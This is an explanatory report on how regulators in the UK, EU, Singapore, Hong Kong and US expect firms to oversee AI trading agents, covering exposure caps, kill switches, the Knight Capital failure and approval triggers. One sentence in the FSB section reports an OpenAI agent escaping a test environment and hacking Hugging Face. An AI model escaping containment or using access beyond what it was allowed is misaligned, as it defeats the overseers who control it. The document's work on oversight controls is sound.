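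The law can still hold a person responsible in such a case. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes the review's conclusion that firms and individuals remain accountable even where parts of a model's behaviour are "outside their direct control". A manager usually still controls whether to use the model, what it may do and how much money it can move. Her position is weakest when a supplier changes the model without telling her, so a right to notice of changes is worth putting in the contract.

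Mills expects retail firms to set human checkpoints by risk, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger controls for actions that involve large sums or materially affect a customer. The Mills Review sets no threshold in pounds and does not assign specific trades to either group.

Mills calls human oversight important but "not a simple safeguard", because it weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust the model too readily. He wants firms to decide where approval is necessary, what reviewers should see and how to record their challenges. In the wealth manager's case, a screen that shows only "Sell 2,000 units: approve?" would give the reviewer little chance of spotting the currency mistake. Showing the client's target mix and the value of the sale in pounds would help.

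Consent raises a related problem under the Consumer Duty. A customer may agree once to let the agent manage her savings, and the agent may then make thousands of small decisions over the following months. Mills doubts that one-off consent is enough and notes that customers may suffer harm before they are aware of it. He expects ongoing mandates that customers can withdraw to replace one-time approval. He also points out that payment frameworks still assume a human approves.

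Firms did not ask Mills for different rules, and none argued for changing the accountability model in the Senior Managers Regime. He found the overall framework sound. This is weaker evidence for the rules than it seems, because firms have good reason to prefer rules they already know. Mills also reports that most of the agents firms were piloting or deploying had a limited scope and human oversight, so the rules have had little testing at the levels of autonomy where he expects problems.

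He therefore recommends guidance on how both regimes apply as firms delegate more, and a common protocol to establish an agent's identity and authority. He thinks some frameworks will need to adapt if systems move beyond the approver level to full autonomy. He writes more bluntly in his foreword that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well" with current regulation or with what the British public wants. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* called that comment "frank and telling".

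One in five UK adults told the Mills review's researchers they were open to AI making decisions for them, although Freshfields (2026) notes that consumers are currently most comfortable with AI as an aid. Mills would also leave key decisions at the FCA to human supervisors. Slaughter and May explain that the regulator would develop its own AI to the consultant and approver levels but not to the observer level.

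### What the FCA has published since

UK regulators do not plan rules specific to AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they consider existing frameworks sufficient, including the two above and the rules on outsourcing, operational resilience and model risk. Firms had trouble applying these to new uses of AI, and early in 2026 a parliamentary committee called for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year.

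The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October and updated on 1 December, gives examples of good practices and areas for improvement. The FCA took them from its supervision, discussions with industry and AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's help. Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), identify the three main subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. They advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence.

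The examples are only guidance, but a firm that ignores them takes a risk. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers expect the FCA to follow up with supervision and enforcement after it detected failings at more than 200 firms. Rundle, in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), complained that the examples do little to clarify what the FCA expects. He has a point, because the wealth manager cannot work out the minimum required of it from an example of another firm's good practice. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reported on 30 November that the FCA wants clear limits on what AI agents can do, to protect consumers.

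The FCA's page on agentic AI, dated 24 November, is more specific about what a firm must be able to show. As Albu reports, a regulated firm should understand how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and what controls it needs to manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". FINRA's supervision rule lets a US broker review its agent's trades the next morning. A UK firm whose only control was a next-morning review would find it hard to meet the FCA's real-time expectation, though adding automatic limits that act at once could fill the gap.

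The FCA does not require customers to approve each transaction. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes separate guidance in which the regulator tells consumers that they can approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits set in advance. Firms have to establish how customers give this authority and whether they understand how much they are giving, and a ticked box deep in the terms and conditions would be poor evidence that they do.

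Some agent products may need authorisation, such as those that give financial advice, arrange credit or provide payment services. Albu notes that the FCA has said it will use its powers against firms that operate without authorisation. Business Quarter points out that a product can come to need authorisation as it gains features. For example, an app that only compares savings rates might not need it until the developer adds a button that moves the money. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers, so its expectations will probably develop further.

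### The European Union

The EU has a binding law on human oversight of AI, but it does not cover the wealth manager's agent. Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
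- remain aware of the tendency to trust its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Even for a high-risk system, Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remotely identifying people from biometric data, such as faces, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This suggests that the drafters deliberately chose not to require approval before action for other high-risk uses.

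The Act lists two financial uses as high-risk: judging whether an individual is creditworthy, and assessing risk or setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance. Trading and payments are not on the list. If a broker uses AI to decide whether a retail client can borrow money to buy shares, that system may therefore be high-risk, but the agent that buys the shares is outside Article 14. The European Commission can add uses, but only within the areas already listed and on grounds of health, safety or fundamental rights. Trading would be hard to add on those grounds because the main concerns are financial losses and unstable markets.

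The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

Ordinary investment law matters more for the agent. Under a regulation that supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm that manages portfolios through an automated system is still fully responsible for checking that its decisions suit the client. The rule expressly includes an automated "decision to trade", so the wealth manager would still be responsible for that check if its software moved a cautious retiree in Paris into technology shares. ESMA said in a 2024 public statement that a firm's management body remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

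In February 2026, ESMA issued a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading for the national authorities that supervise trading firms. Such briefings encourage authorities to apply the law consistently and are not binding. The binding controls on automated orders are in RTS 6, which requires firms to monitor their algorithms in real time but does not require them to approve each order.

### Singapore

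In November 2025, MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, proposed guidelines rather than rules on managing AI risk for all financial institutions, and took comments until the end of January 2026. The proposal covers generative AI and agents, and would make a firm's board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. Firms would have 12 months to adapt after MAS issued the final text.

Under MAS's proposal, a firm would list its uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The firm would then apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to those ratings. The wealth manager's agent would probably rate high on all three, because it handles clients' savings, uses a complex model and acts on its own. The firm would have to justify the oversight it chose, but MAS did not propose that a person approve every trade.

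MAS guidelines, whether draft or final, do not bind firms, but MAS may consider how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm's risk. This includes its 2020 guidelines on individual accountability, under which firms should identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions. The 2020 guidelines have a similar purpose to the UK regime but do not create a comparable legal duty for each manager.

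Singapore's most direct advice on approval is in a voluntary framework for AI agents in any industry, published in January 2026 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates technology and media. The framework advises organisations to define the points at which a person must approve an agent's action, especially when the action is high-stakes or irreversible. It gives payments as an example of an irreversible action. A fund purchase is also hard to undo, but if every irreversible trade required approval, the wealth manager's agent could do little on its own. The firm would need a further test, such as the size of the trade, to decide which trades a person must approve.

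### Hong Kong

Of the four jurisdictions, Hong Kong comes closest to requiring approval of individual outputs, though for advice rather than trades. Its securities regulator, the SFC, issued a circular on generative AI language models in November 2024. The circular makes senior management responsible for their use and sets out expectations for managing models, cybersecurity and outside suppliers. The SFC treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these, it expects a human in the loop to check the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user.

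This requirement fits agents awkwardly because it depends on there being a recommendation to check. If the wealth manager's agent drafts a recommendation to sell a bond fund, an employee should check it before the client reads it. If the client has authorised the firm to trade and the agent sells the fund itself, there is no recommendation to check, although a mistake would cost the client money immediately. Firms would be unwise to use this gap to remove human checks from these riskier trades, because the circular's general expectations still apply to the model. In November 2026, the SFC set out plans for guidance on AI agents, which could settle the point.

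Under the SFC's code of conduct, a firm may trade for a client only if the client has authorised that particular transaction or has given written authority to trade without asking each time. An employee of the firm who exercises that written authority must hold a licence. Software cannot hold a licence, so it is safest to make a named person with one responsible for the agent's trades. Making a named person responsible is also safest under FINRA Rule 3260.

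Hong Kong firms must also name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions, including risk management and information technology. The SFC can treat a breach of the code as evidence that a firm or person is no longer fit to hold a licence, although neither the code nor circulars are legislation.

### How the four compare

| | Who is accountable | What is binding | What only advises | Must a person approve single actions? |
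|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | The firm and named senior managers | Senior Managers Regime and Consumer Duty | Mills Review, FCA examples and agentic AI page | No. Customers may choose to approve each transaction |
| EU | The firm and its management body | MiFID II and RTS 6. AI Act Article 14 binds only high-risk systems | ESMA's statement and briefing | No. Article 14 requires the ability to override and stop, and does not cover trading |
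| Singapore | The firm, its board and senior management | Securities laws, regulations and MAS notices | MAS guidelines and the government's framework for agents | No. The framework advises approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Hong Kong | The firm and its managers in charge | Securities law and licence conditions | SFC code and circulars, though breaches can affect a licence | Yes, by the client, unless the client has given written authority. Staff should check AI advice before clients see it |

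The wealth manager could run its agent in all four places with one set of limits and one named manager, chosen to meet the UK's requirements. But using one approval process everywhere would slow the agent down in places where the law doesn't require it. If the firm sends AI-written recommendations to clients in Hong Kong, it needs staff there to check them first. In London it needs controls that work while the agent is trading, and in Paris it must be able to show that each automated decision suited the client.

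## Setting automatic limits and a kill switch

Requiring a person to approve each trade slows an agent to human speed, but reviewing trades the next morning is too late to prevent any of them. Regulators faced this problem well before AI agents, because trading algorithms already sent orders faster than anyone could read them. They required firms to have software check every order, while people set the limits, watch the results and shut the system down if something goes wrong.

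The main binding rules are SEC Rule 15c3-5 in the United States and RTS 6 in the European Union. The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. An agent's orders have to pass the same checks as a trading algorithm's.

### The US market access rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. Until then, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no check by the broker on the way. The rule ended that practice. It covers any broker-dealer that can send orders to an exchange or an alternative trading system, whether it trades for customers or with its own money. The broker's system must be reasonably designed to prevent two kinds of order:

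- **Orders that exceed a credit or capital limit.** The broker sets a limit in advance for each customer and for itself, and it applies to all of their orders together. If a customer's agent has a $500,000 limit and has already bought $480,000 of shares, the broker must reject its next order for $30,000, however ordinary that order looks.
- **Orders that look like mistakes.** These are orders whose price or size is outside set limits, either singly or over a short period, and orders that seem to duplicate earlier ones.

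The broker must also block orders in securities that the customer may not trade, and let only authorised people and accounts use its trading systems. Its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, but the rule does not require a person to approve trades beforehand.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of all these controls, according to the rule text reprinted in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*. A company that sells a trading agent may build spending limits into it, but the broker cannot rely on them in place of its own. Only a customer that is itself a broker-dealer may take over some of the regulatory checks, and never the credit, price and size limits. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* reports the SEC staff's 2014 view that such a customer must also be better placed to run the checks and not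 be trading for its own account.

The broker must review at least once a year whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, the chief executive bases this certification on periodic tests of the controls. The rule does not cover futures, for which the CFTC's 2020 principles require exchanges to apply pre-trade controls.

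A proposed change to US share trading rules will probably make little difference to the limits on an agent's orders. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, which generally stops an exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than another exchange is showing. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) notes that the proposal includes "conforming amendments" to the market access rule. That rule mentions Rule 611 only in an exemption for brokers that route orders between exchanges, so the limits should stay as they are. Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) reported in October that a senior SEC official expected the repeal in the first quarter of 2027.

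### The EU and UK rules on algorithmic trading

RTS 6, formally *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. It is much more detailed than the US rule.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats orders written by an agent as algorithmic trading even if a trader approves each one, although EU law defines algorithmic trading as having "limited or no human intervention". If the agent drafts an order for 2,000 shares at €14 and a trader presses send, software has still determined the price and quantity, so RTS 6 applies. It would not apply if the agent only pointed out that the share looked cheap and the trader wrote and sent the order herself. The briefing is not binding, but national supervisors are likely to follow it and require automatic limits even when a trader approves every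 order.

Before launch, the firm must test the algorithm away from live markets, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise it. The firm also sets limits on how many securities the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of venues it may use. A substantial update needs new authorisation. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting when they retrain a machine learning component or replace an outside provider, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

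Once the algorithm is running, software must apply these controls to its orders:

| Control | What it does | Agent error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders outside a set price range | Offering €140 for a €14 share |
| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth too much money | Spending a month's budget in one order |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for too many shares or units | Entering the amount in euros as the number of shares |
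| Message limit | Stops the algorithm sending too many new, changed or cancelled orders | Revising the same order hundreds of times a second |
| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a set number of repeated executions | Buying again because it missed the confirmation |

After a throttle disables the system, a designated employee has to turn it back on. This human checkpoint depends on how often the algorithm has repeated itself, not on the merits of any one order.

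ESMA says that firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks as well. Traders should not be able to override a hard block on their own or avoid it by splitting the order. To override a soft block, a trader should have to take an active step, such as retyping the order, because traders can dismiss a pop-up without reading it, as one did in Citigroup's 2022 trading error. When an agent places the orders, the firm also has to check that the warning reaches a person. A soft block that the agent can dismiss itself is not a human checkpoint.

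RTS 6 requires people to approve an order before execution only if the firm's own controls have blocked it and the firm still wants to send it. This must be a temporary exception for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it.

Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk control function must also monitor all algorithmic trading in real time. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of its traders, and thinks an IT department lacks the power to challenge them. Alerts must reach the people monitoring within five seconds of the event, but RTS 6 requires only a timely response, with no fixed deadline.

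The firm must also be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all venues, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one agent without stopping the rest. Every year it must assess its own compliance and test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

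The UK version has the same main controls. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of how principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, were complying. According to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, the FCA introduced no new rules but signalled continued scrutiny. The law firm CMS reports that most of the firms understood their obligations, but their compliance varied significantly. The FCA has also consulted on moving some related EU-derived rules into its own rulebook and revoking others, in a consultation that closed in October 2026. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* lists RTS 1, 7 and 8 among the texts affected but not RTS 6, so firms should keep complying with RTS 6.

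In both systems, people decide what the software may do and when to stop it, while software decides on nearly every order:

| Stage | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Staff set credit, capital, price and size limits | A designated person authorises the algorithm, and staff set its limits |
| Each order | Software accepts or rejects it | Software accepts or rejects it. People decide only on blocked orders that the firm still wants to send |
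| During trading | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | The trader and an independent risk function watch in real time |
| Shutdown | The rule names no kill switch, but the SEC has penalised a firm that lacked guidance on when to disconnect | Staff must be able to cancel all open orders at once |
| Every year | The firm reviews its controls and the chief executive certifies them | The firm assesses itself and runs stress tests, and senior management approves the report |

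### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker-dealer that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lacked guidance on when to disconnect. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. No AI was involved, but the case shows the risk of relying on people to notice and stop a fast system. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings, explains what went wrong.

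Knight had to update its order router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was full, and nobody had tested the function since. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order that had once switched Power Peg on.

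The router ran on eight servers. In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to seven of them and missed the eighth. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

At 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. The emails could have led someone to the fault in time, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

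When the market opened, the new flag triggered Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders after the parent orders were filled. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold short. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

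Knight had controls, but they were in the wrong places. Its checks for mistaken orders came before the router, so they could not catch an error that the router created. A later price limit did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to a system that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so a working block at $2 million would have taken effect in about a second.

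Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits, and fell behind when volumes were high. The account also held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell which source was responsible. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and left its technology team to look for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

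The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the market access rule and made the firm hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The SEC also faulted the chief executive's annual certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied.

Nine months before the disaster, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. When an agent makes a small, odd mistake, the firm should also ask which control should have stopped the order.

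### Working out a limit

Suppose an investment firm lets an agent send up to 20 orders a minute, each for up to $50,000. If the agent starts buying by mistake and every order fills, the firm's exposure can grow by $1 million a minute (20 × $50,000) without any single order exceeding the $50,000 limit.

The firm's staff need three minutes to notice an alert, find out which agent is responsible, decide that it is wrong and stop it. By then the exposure has reached $3 million. A faster alert would barely help, because the agent adds only about $83,000 in the five seconds that RTS 6 allows for an alert. The rest builds up while people read, think and call each other.

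A $2 million cap on total exposure stops the agent after two minutes, one minute sooner than the staff would have. If the staff are at lunch and take 20 minutes to respond, the cap still limits exposure to $2 million instead of $20 million.

The cap works only if the firm counts the right things:

- **Open orders.** Suppose the firm counts only completed trades and hears of them 30 seconds late. The agent can then send another $500,000 of orders before the cap takes effect. RTS 6 avoids this by requiring firms to include every order in their pre-trade limits as soon as they send it. Knight's position limits left out open orders.
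- **Purchases and sales separately.** An agent that has bought $2 million of one company's shares and sold short $2 million of another's has a net position of zero, but could lose money on both. The cap should cover the total of $4 million.
- **Every agent and every broker.** Ten agents with a $2 million cap each can build up $20 million between them. Similarly, an agent with accounts at three brokers could reach $2 million at each one, because no broker can see the other two accounts. The firm that runs the agent therefore needs its own cap across all of them.
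- **Pieces of a larger order.** If the agent splits a $400,000 purchase into ten orders, the firm should check the running total as well as each piece. ESMA expects this, partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop, and the same check after Knight's router would have caught Power Peg.

A firm should base the cap on the loss it can bear. If the shares could fall 5% before anyone sells them, a $2 million position could lose $100,000. A firm that can afford to lose only $50,000 needs a $1 million cap, which the agent would reach in one minute.

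Some firms may want a person to decide before the cap stops the agent, perhaps because stopping halfway through a client's order is costly. A soft block at $1.5 million would warn staff after 90 seconds, but leave them only 30 seconds before the agent reached the cap. The soft block could also slow the agent to three orders a minute. The agent would then take three minutes and 20 seconds to reach $2 million, which gives staff the three minutes they need.

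Without a cap, the firm would have to slow the agent down all day. It could allow only 13 orders a minute to keep exposure below $2 million during the three minutes someone might take to react. Even then, someone would always have to react within three minutes, which I would not expect any trading desk to manage every day.

### What it takes to stop an agent

A cap stops an agent from adding to its exposure, but the agent keeps running and may still be reading data, starting other tasks or making payments. Stopping it completely takes more work than stopping a trading algorithm.

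After the kill switch stops the agent, someone has to decide whether to keep, hedge or sell its open positions. Selling everything automatically is risky because a rush of sales can push prices down and turn a small error into a large loss. RTS 6 requires firms to have other ways of managing outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. The firm should therefore name the person who takes over the positions and keep a list of the positions that does not depend on the agent.

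An agent may hand parts of its task to sub-agents, for example one that watches prices and another that places orders. If the firm stops only the main agent, the sub-agents may keep following its last instructions. Each sub-agent's permissions should come from the main agent's and end when those do, and every order should carry an identifier that shows which agent started the chain. Scheduled tasks need the same controls, because they may otherwise place orders after the agent has been stopped.

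The agent may hold passwords or access keys for brokers, banks and data services. Turning off the agent's program does not cancel these, and another program could still use them. The firm should be able to withdraw them at the broker or bank, and should check whether doing so also closes open connections. Withdrawing a key usually leaves existing orders in the market, so staff should cancel those orders first or have another way to cancel them.

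An instant transfer will probably have gone through before anyone presses the kill switch, but the firm may still be able to withdraw a payment that is waiting in a batch. Some payments should continue, so a person or a simpler system must be ready to take them over. For example, if the agent normally pays the margin on a futures position, stopping all its payments could put the firm in default.

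These complications are a good reason to shut an agent down in stages. ESMA describes a range of responses, from stopping an algorithm in one security or for one client to withdrawing from the market altogether. For the agent in the example, a firm might use these four:

| Stage | When it starts | What stops | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Exposure reaches $1.5 million, or the agent triggers several soft blocks | All but three orders a minute | Software |
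| Stop adding exposure | Exposure reaches $2 million | Orders that would increase a position | Software or the trader |
| Stop the agent | Staff cannot explain its orders, or a control has failed | All its orders, sub-agents and credentials | The trader, risk or compliance staff |
| Disconnect the desk | Staff cannot tell which system is at fault | All automated orders from the desk | Risk staff or a named senior manager |

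Staff should be able to skip stages. Knight's staff could not identify the source of the orders, and disconnecting the router while they searched would have prevented most of the loss.

Any one of several people should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, because a mistaken stop usually costs far less than a late one. Restarting should take more than one person, including someone from risk management who understands what went wrong. RTS 6 requires compliance staff either to have access to the kill functionality or to be able at all times to reach someone who has it. The firm also has to write down when to use the kill functionality, which helps a junior employee who is alone on the desk and afraid of halting a profitable strategy.

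The kill switch should be outside the agent, and the agent should have no permission to change it. FMSB makes the same point about limits, and warns that AI within the control layer could create new risks for the whole market. If an outside company runs the agent, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend or end the agent's trading without that company's consent. A button on the supplier's website is not enough if the site might be down or the supplier has to approve the request. The firm could instead block the agent's orders at its own gateway, the last system they pass through before reaching the broker. The broker can also reject orders under its own controls, so the firm should keep the phone number of the broker's trading desk available.

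### Rehearsing a shutdown

RTS 6 requires firms to test their continuity arrangements, including shutdown, every year. ESMA also expects firms to test their pre-trade controls before first use, after a major change to them, and after any event that suggests they may not be working. An agent probably needs testing more than once a year, because it may gain new tools or connections between annual tests.

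A useful rehearsal starts without warning. In a test environment, the firm has a copy of the agent send 20 needless orders a minute and measures how long staff take to stop it. Staff then check that the open orders have gone, new ones fail, every sub-agent has stopped and the old credentials no longer work. If stopping the agent takes six minutes instead of the expected three, the firm's $2 million cap matters even more than it thought. The firm can also turn the cap off in the test to see whether the kill switch works alone.

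Some rehearsals should take place early in the morning or when the usual trader is on holiday. RTS 6 requires firms to test how they would reach staff outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. The team should also practise restarting the agent, because an agent that restarts with an old task list may send orders that staff had cancelled or repeat a payment that had already gone through.

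Firms could also run an exercise, based on Knight's attempt to repair its servers, in which the most obvious fix makes the problem worse. Staff who have done it are more likely to stop the system before they try to repair it.

### Orders that pass every check

Automatic limits catch orders that are too large, too frequent or badly priced, but they don't check whether an order suits the client. Suppose a retired client with $500,000 asks an agent for a safe income, and the agent takes this to mean the highest yield. Over two weeks it puts $300,000 into one fund of risky bonds, in 15 orders of $20,000. The client has the money, the prices are fair and no order is a duplicate, so every order passes and nobody is alerted to press the kill switch.

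Manipulation can also get past automatic limits. FMSB gives the example of an agent that learns to place large orders and quickly cancel them. A message limit might catch this if it happened hundreds of times a minute, but probably not if it happened twice an hour. Another of its examples is an agent that mistakes the price rise caused by its own buying for a signal to buy more. FMSB concludes that firms need both limits on each order and detective controls, which look for prohibited patterns across many orders.

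Detective controls are slower. RTS 6 requires automated surveillance for market manipulation, but alerts can arrive as late as the start of the next trading day, or the end of the next trading day if the process is partly manual. An agent that starts manipulating prices on Monday morning without breaking any limit could therefore continue until Tuesday. The firm could run some of the surveillance checks during the day, but it would have to handle more false alarms.

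The rules also let firms choose most of the numbers. A firm can set a maximum order value so high that no order ever reaches it and still have controls that look complete on paper. After a flash crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, EU supervisors jointly examined firms' pre-trade controls. ESMA reports that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but practices often differed and were not always robust. It now expects firms to justify their limits with data and to count how often each one triggers. A limit that has not triggered in a year may be too loose, and staff may stop taking a soft block seriously if it triggers every hour.

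For agents, ESMA adds that firms should consider the full range of trading signals that AI may generate when they set their limits. This is hard because, while a firm can list what a conventional algorithm might do, an agent may respond to an unusual news story in a way that nobody thought to test. Basing the limit on the loss the firm can bear is safer than basing it on the agent's past behavior.

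Firms can also turn some of the client's instructions into limits. If the retired client's mandate allowed no more than 20% of her savings in any one fund, software could have blocked further bond purchases after the fifth order, when the total reached $100,000. But someone would have had to think of that limit before the agent made the mistake.

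## Deciding which actions must wait for human approval

The retired client's agent bought risky bonds in orders that every automatic limit allowed. A person who saw the first order next to her request for a safe income would probably have stopped it. But a firm that has a person review every order loses most of the speed it wanted from an agent, so it uses approval triggers, which hold an action for review only if it meets a set condition.

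### What the FSB recommends

The most specific international advice on triggers comes from the FSB, which published 12 sound practices in draft in June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. In the draft of Sound Practice 10, the FSB says that human oversight should suit the stakes, risk, complexity and autonomy of a use of AI, and how well people can explain its results. Oversight is meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A clerk who can see an agent's orders but needs the desk head's permission to reject one lacks the necessary authority.

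For AI agents, the draft lists controls that a firm can combine:

- A person approves high-risk actions and any step outside the scope that people first gave the agent.
- One person, or two (dual authorisation), must approve transactions above a certain value, especially if they use customers' money.
- The agent has no direct access to payment systems, so a person has to carry out the payment.
- The firm decides in advance when the agent will move from one form of oversight to another, based on its performance or a user's request.

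The draft doesn't suggest a value for dual authorisation. Under the last control, for example, a person might approve all of an agent's orders for its first three months, then only watch it, but go back to approving every order if the agent's error rate rises.

The June draft included these controls in a long list of steps that financial institutions take. The final text is firmer. Reuters reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek approval, and that the FSB wants more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. The FSB attributed the change to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks agents bring. Policymakers had also become more worried about AI systems getting around safeguards. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

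The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Firms that apply their existing employee approval limits to agents will therefore need triggers for unusual actions as well as large ones, because agents, as FINRA's Ruppert warned, lack employees' tacit knowledge.

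The final practices are still voluntary. DIGIT describes them as a flexible framework, with more extensive safeguards for large institutions and critical functions. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), which discusses the draft, Skadden expected the practices to influence supervisors. A supervisor may well ask a firm why it has no triggers, even though having none breaks no FSB rule.

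### Keeping the trigger outside the agent

The simplest but least reliable way to create a trigger is to write it into the agent's instructions, such as "Ask before you spend more than $25,000." DX Research Group has run thousands of trading agents with real money. Its *Response to Consultation* reports that when the company moved a statement about fees earlier in the agents' instructions, without changing the wording, the rate at which agents cited the fees rose from 3% to 74%. An agent might just as easily overlook an instruction to ask for approval.

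DX Research Group therefore wants the model only to propose actions, while fixed software outside the model decides whether each one may go ahead. As with a kill switch, the agent should not be able to change that software. The triggers below all assume this arrangement.

### Value and cumulative exposure

A value trigger holds any order or payment above a set amount for human approval. It catches the single mistakes that could cost the most, such as an extra zero. One amount rarely suits every account, because $25,000 is routine in a $10 million portfolio but a quarter of a $100,000 one. A firm with many clients will usually do better to set the limit as a percentage of each portfolio.

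A value trigger misses small orders that are wrong, and an agent can get past it by splitting a large order. It may split the order only because small orders often get better prices. The firm can check the whole order against the trigger before a trading algorithm splits it, but this does not help if the agent never creates a whole order and instead buys a little more each morning.

A trigger on cumulative exposure holds an order for approval when the total over a set period passes a limit. A value trigger of $25,000 per order would have let through all 15 of the retired client's $20,000 orders. A trigger at $50,000 of purchases in five trading days would have held the third order, which took the total to $60,000.

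The period over which purchases are totaled can also leave gaps. If the count restarts every Monday, an agent can buy $45,000 on Friday and another $45,000 on Monday. A rolling five-day total prevents that, but an agent that buys $9,000 a day never exceeds $45,000 in any five days and still reaches $300,000 in seven weeks. The firm can add a longer period, or require approval when any one fund exceeds a set share of the portfolio.

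### New instruments and counterparties

The retired client had presumably never owned the risky bond fund. A trigger on new instruments would have held the first $20,000 order before she lost anything, and the reviewer would have had to answer only whether the fund suited someone who asked for a safe income. A similar trigger holds the first payment to a new payee.

These triggers miss mistakes with familiar funds and payees, such as buying far too much of a fund the client already owns, and they miss changes in a familiar fund's strategy. The easiest way around them is to start small. A reviewer approves a $100 purchase without much thought, the software marks the fund as known, and a $40,000 order then goes through without review. Fraudsters can do the same with a small first invoice.

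The firm can close this gap by approving an amount along with the name, for example up to $20,000 in the fund during the first month. It should also treat a known supplier with new bank details as a new payee, since a fraudster may have sent those details.

### Actions that are hard to undo

The FSB draft warns that people may find it difficult or impossible to override or remedy what an agent has done. Tokenization Systems' *Response to Consultation* says this is by design in agent payments, because the dominant settlement scheme has no chargeback, a way to reverse a payment through the payer's bank or card issuer. A firm that uses such a scheme has good reason to hold payments for human approval that it would let through on a card.

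Trades need a different test because almost none can be reversed once they execute. A firm can instead estimate the cost of getting out of the position. If a client can sell a large share fund for 0.05% less than the purchase price, undoing a mistaken $20,000 purchase costs $10, plus or minus any change in the market. If the fund has a 3% exit charge, undoing the purchase would cost her $600, and she might not be able to leave a private fund for years. The firm could hold for approval any order that would cost more than 1% to undo within a week.

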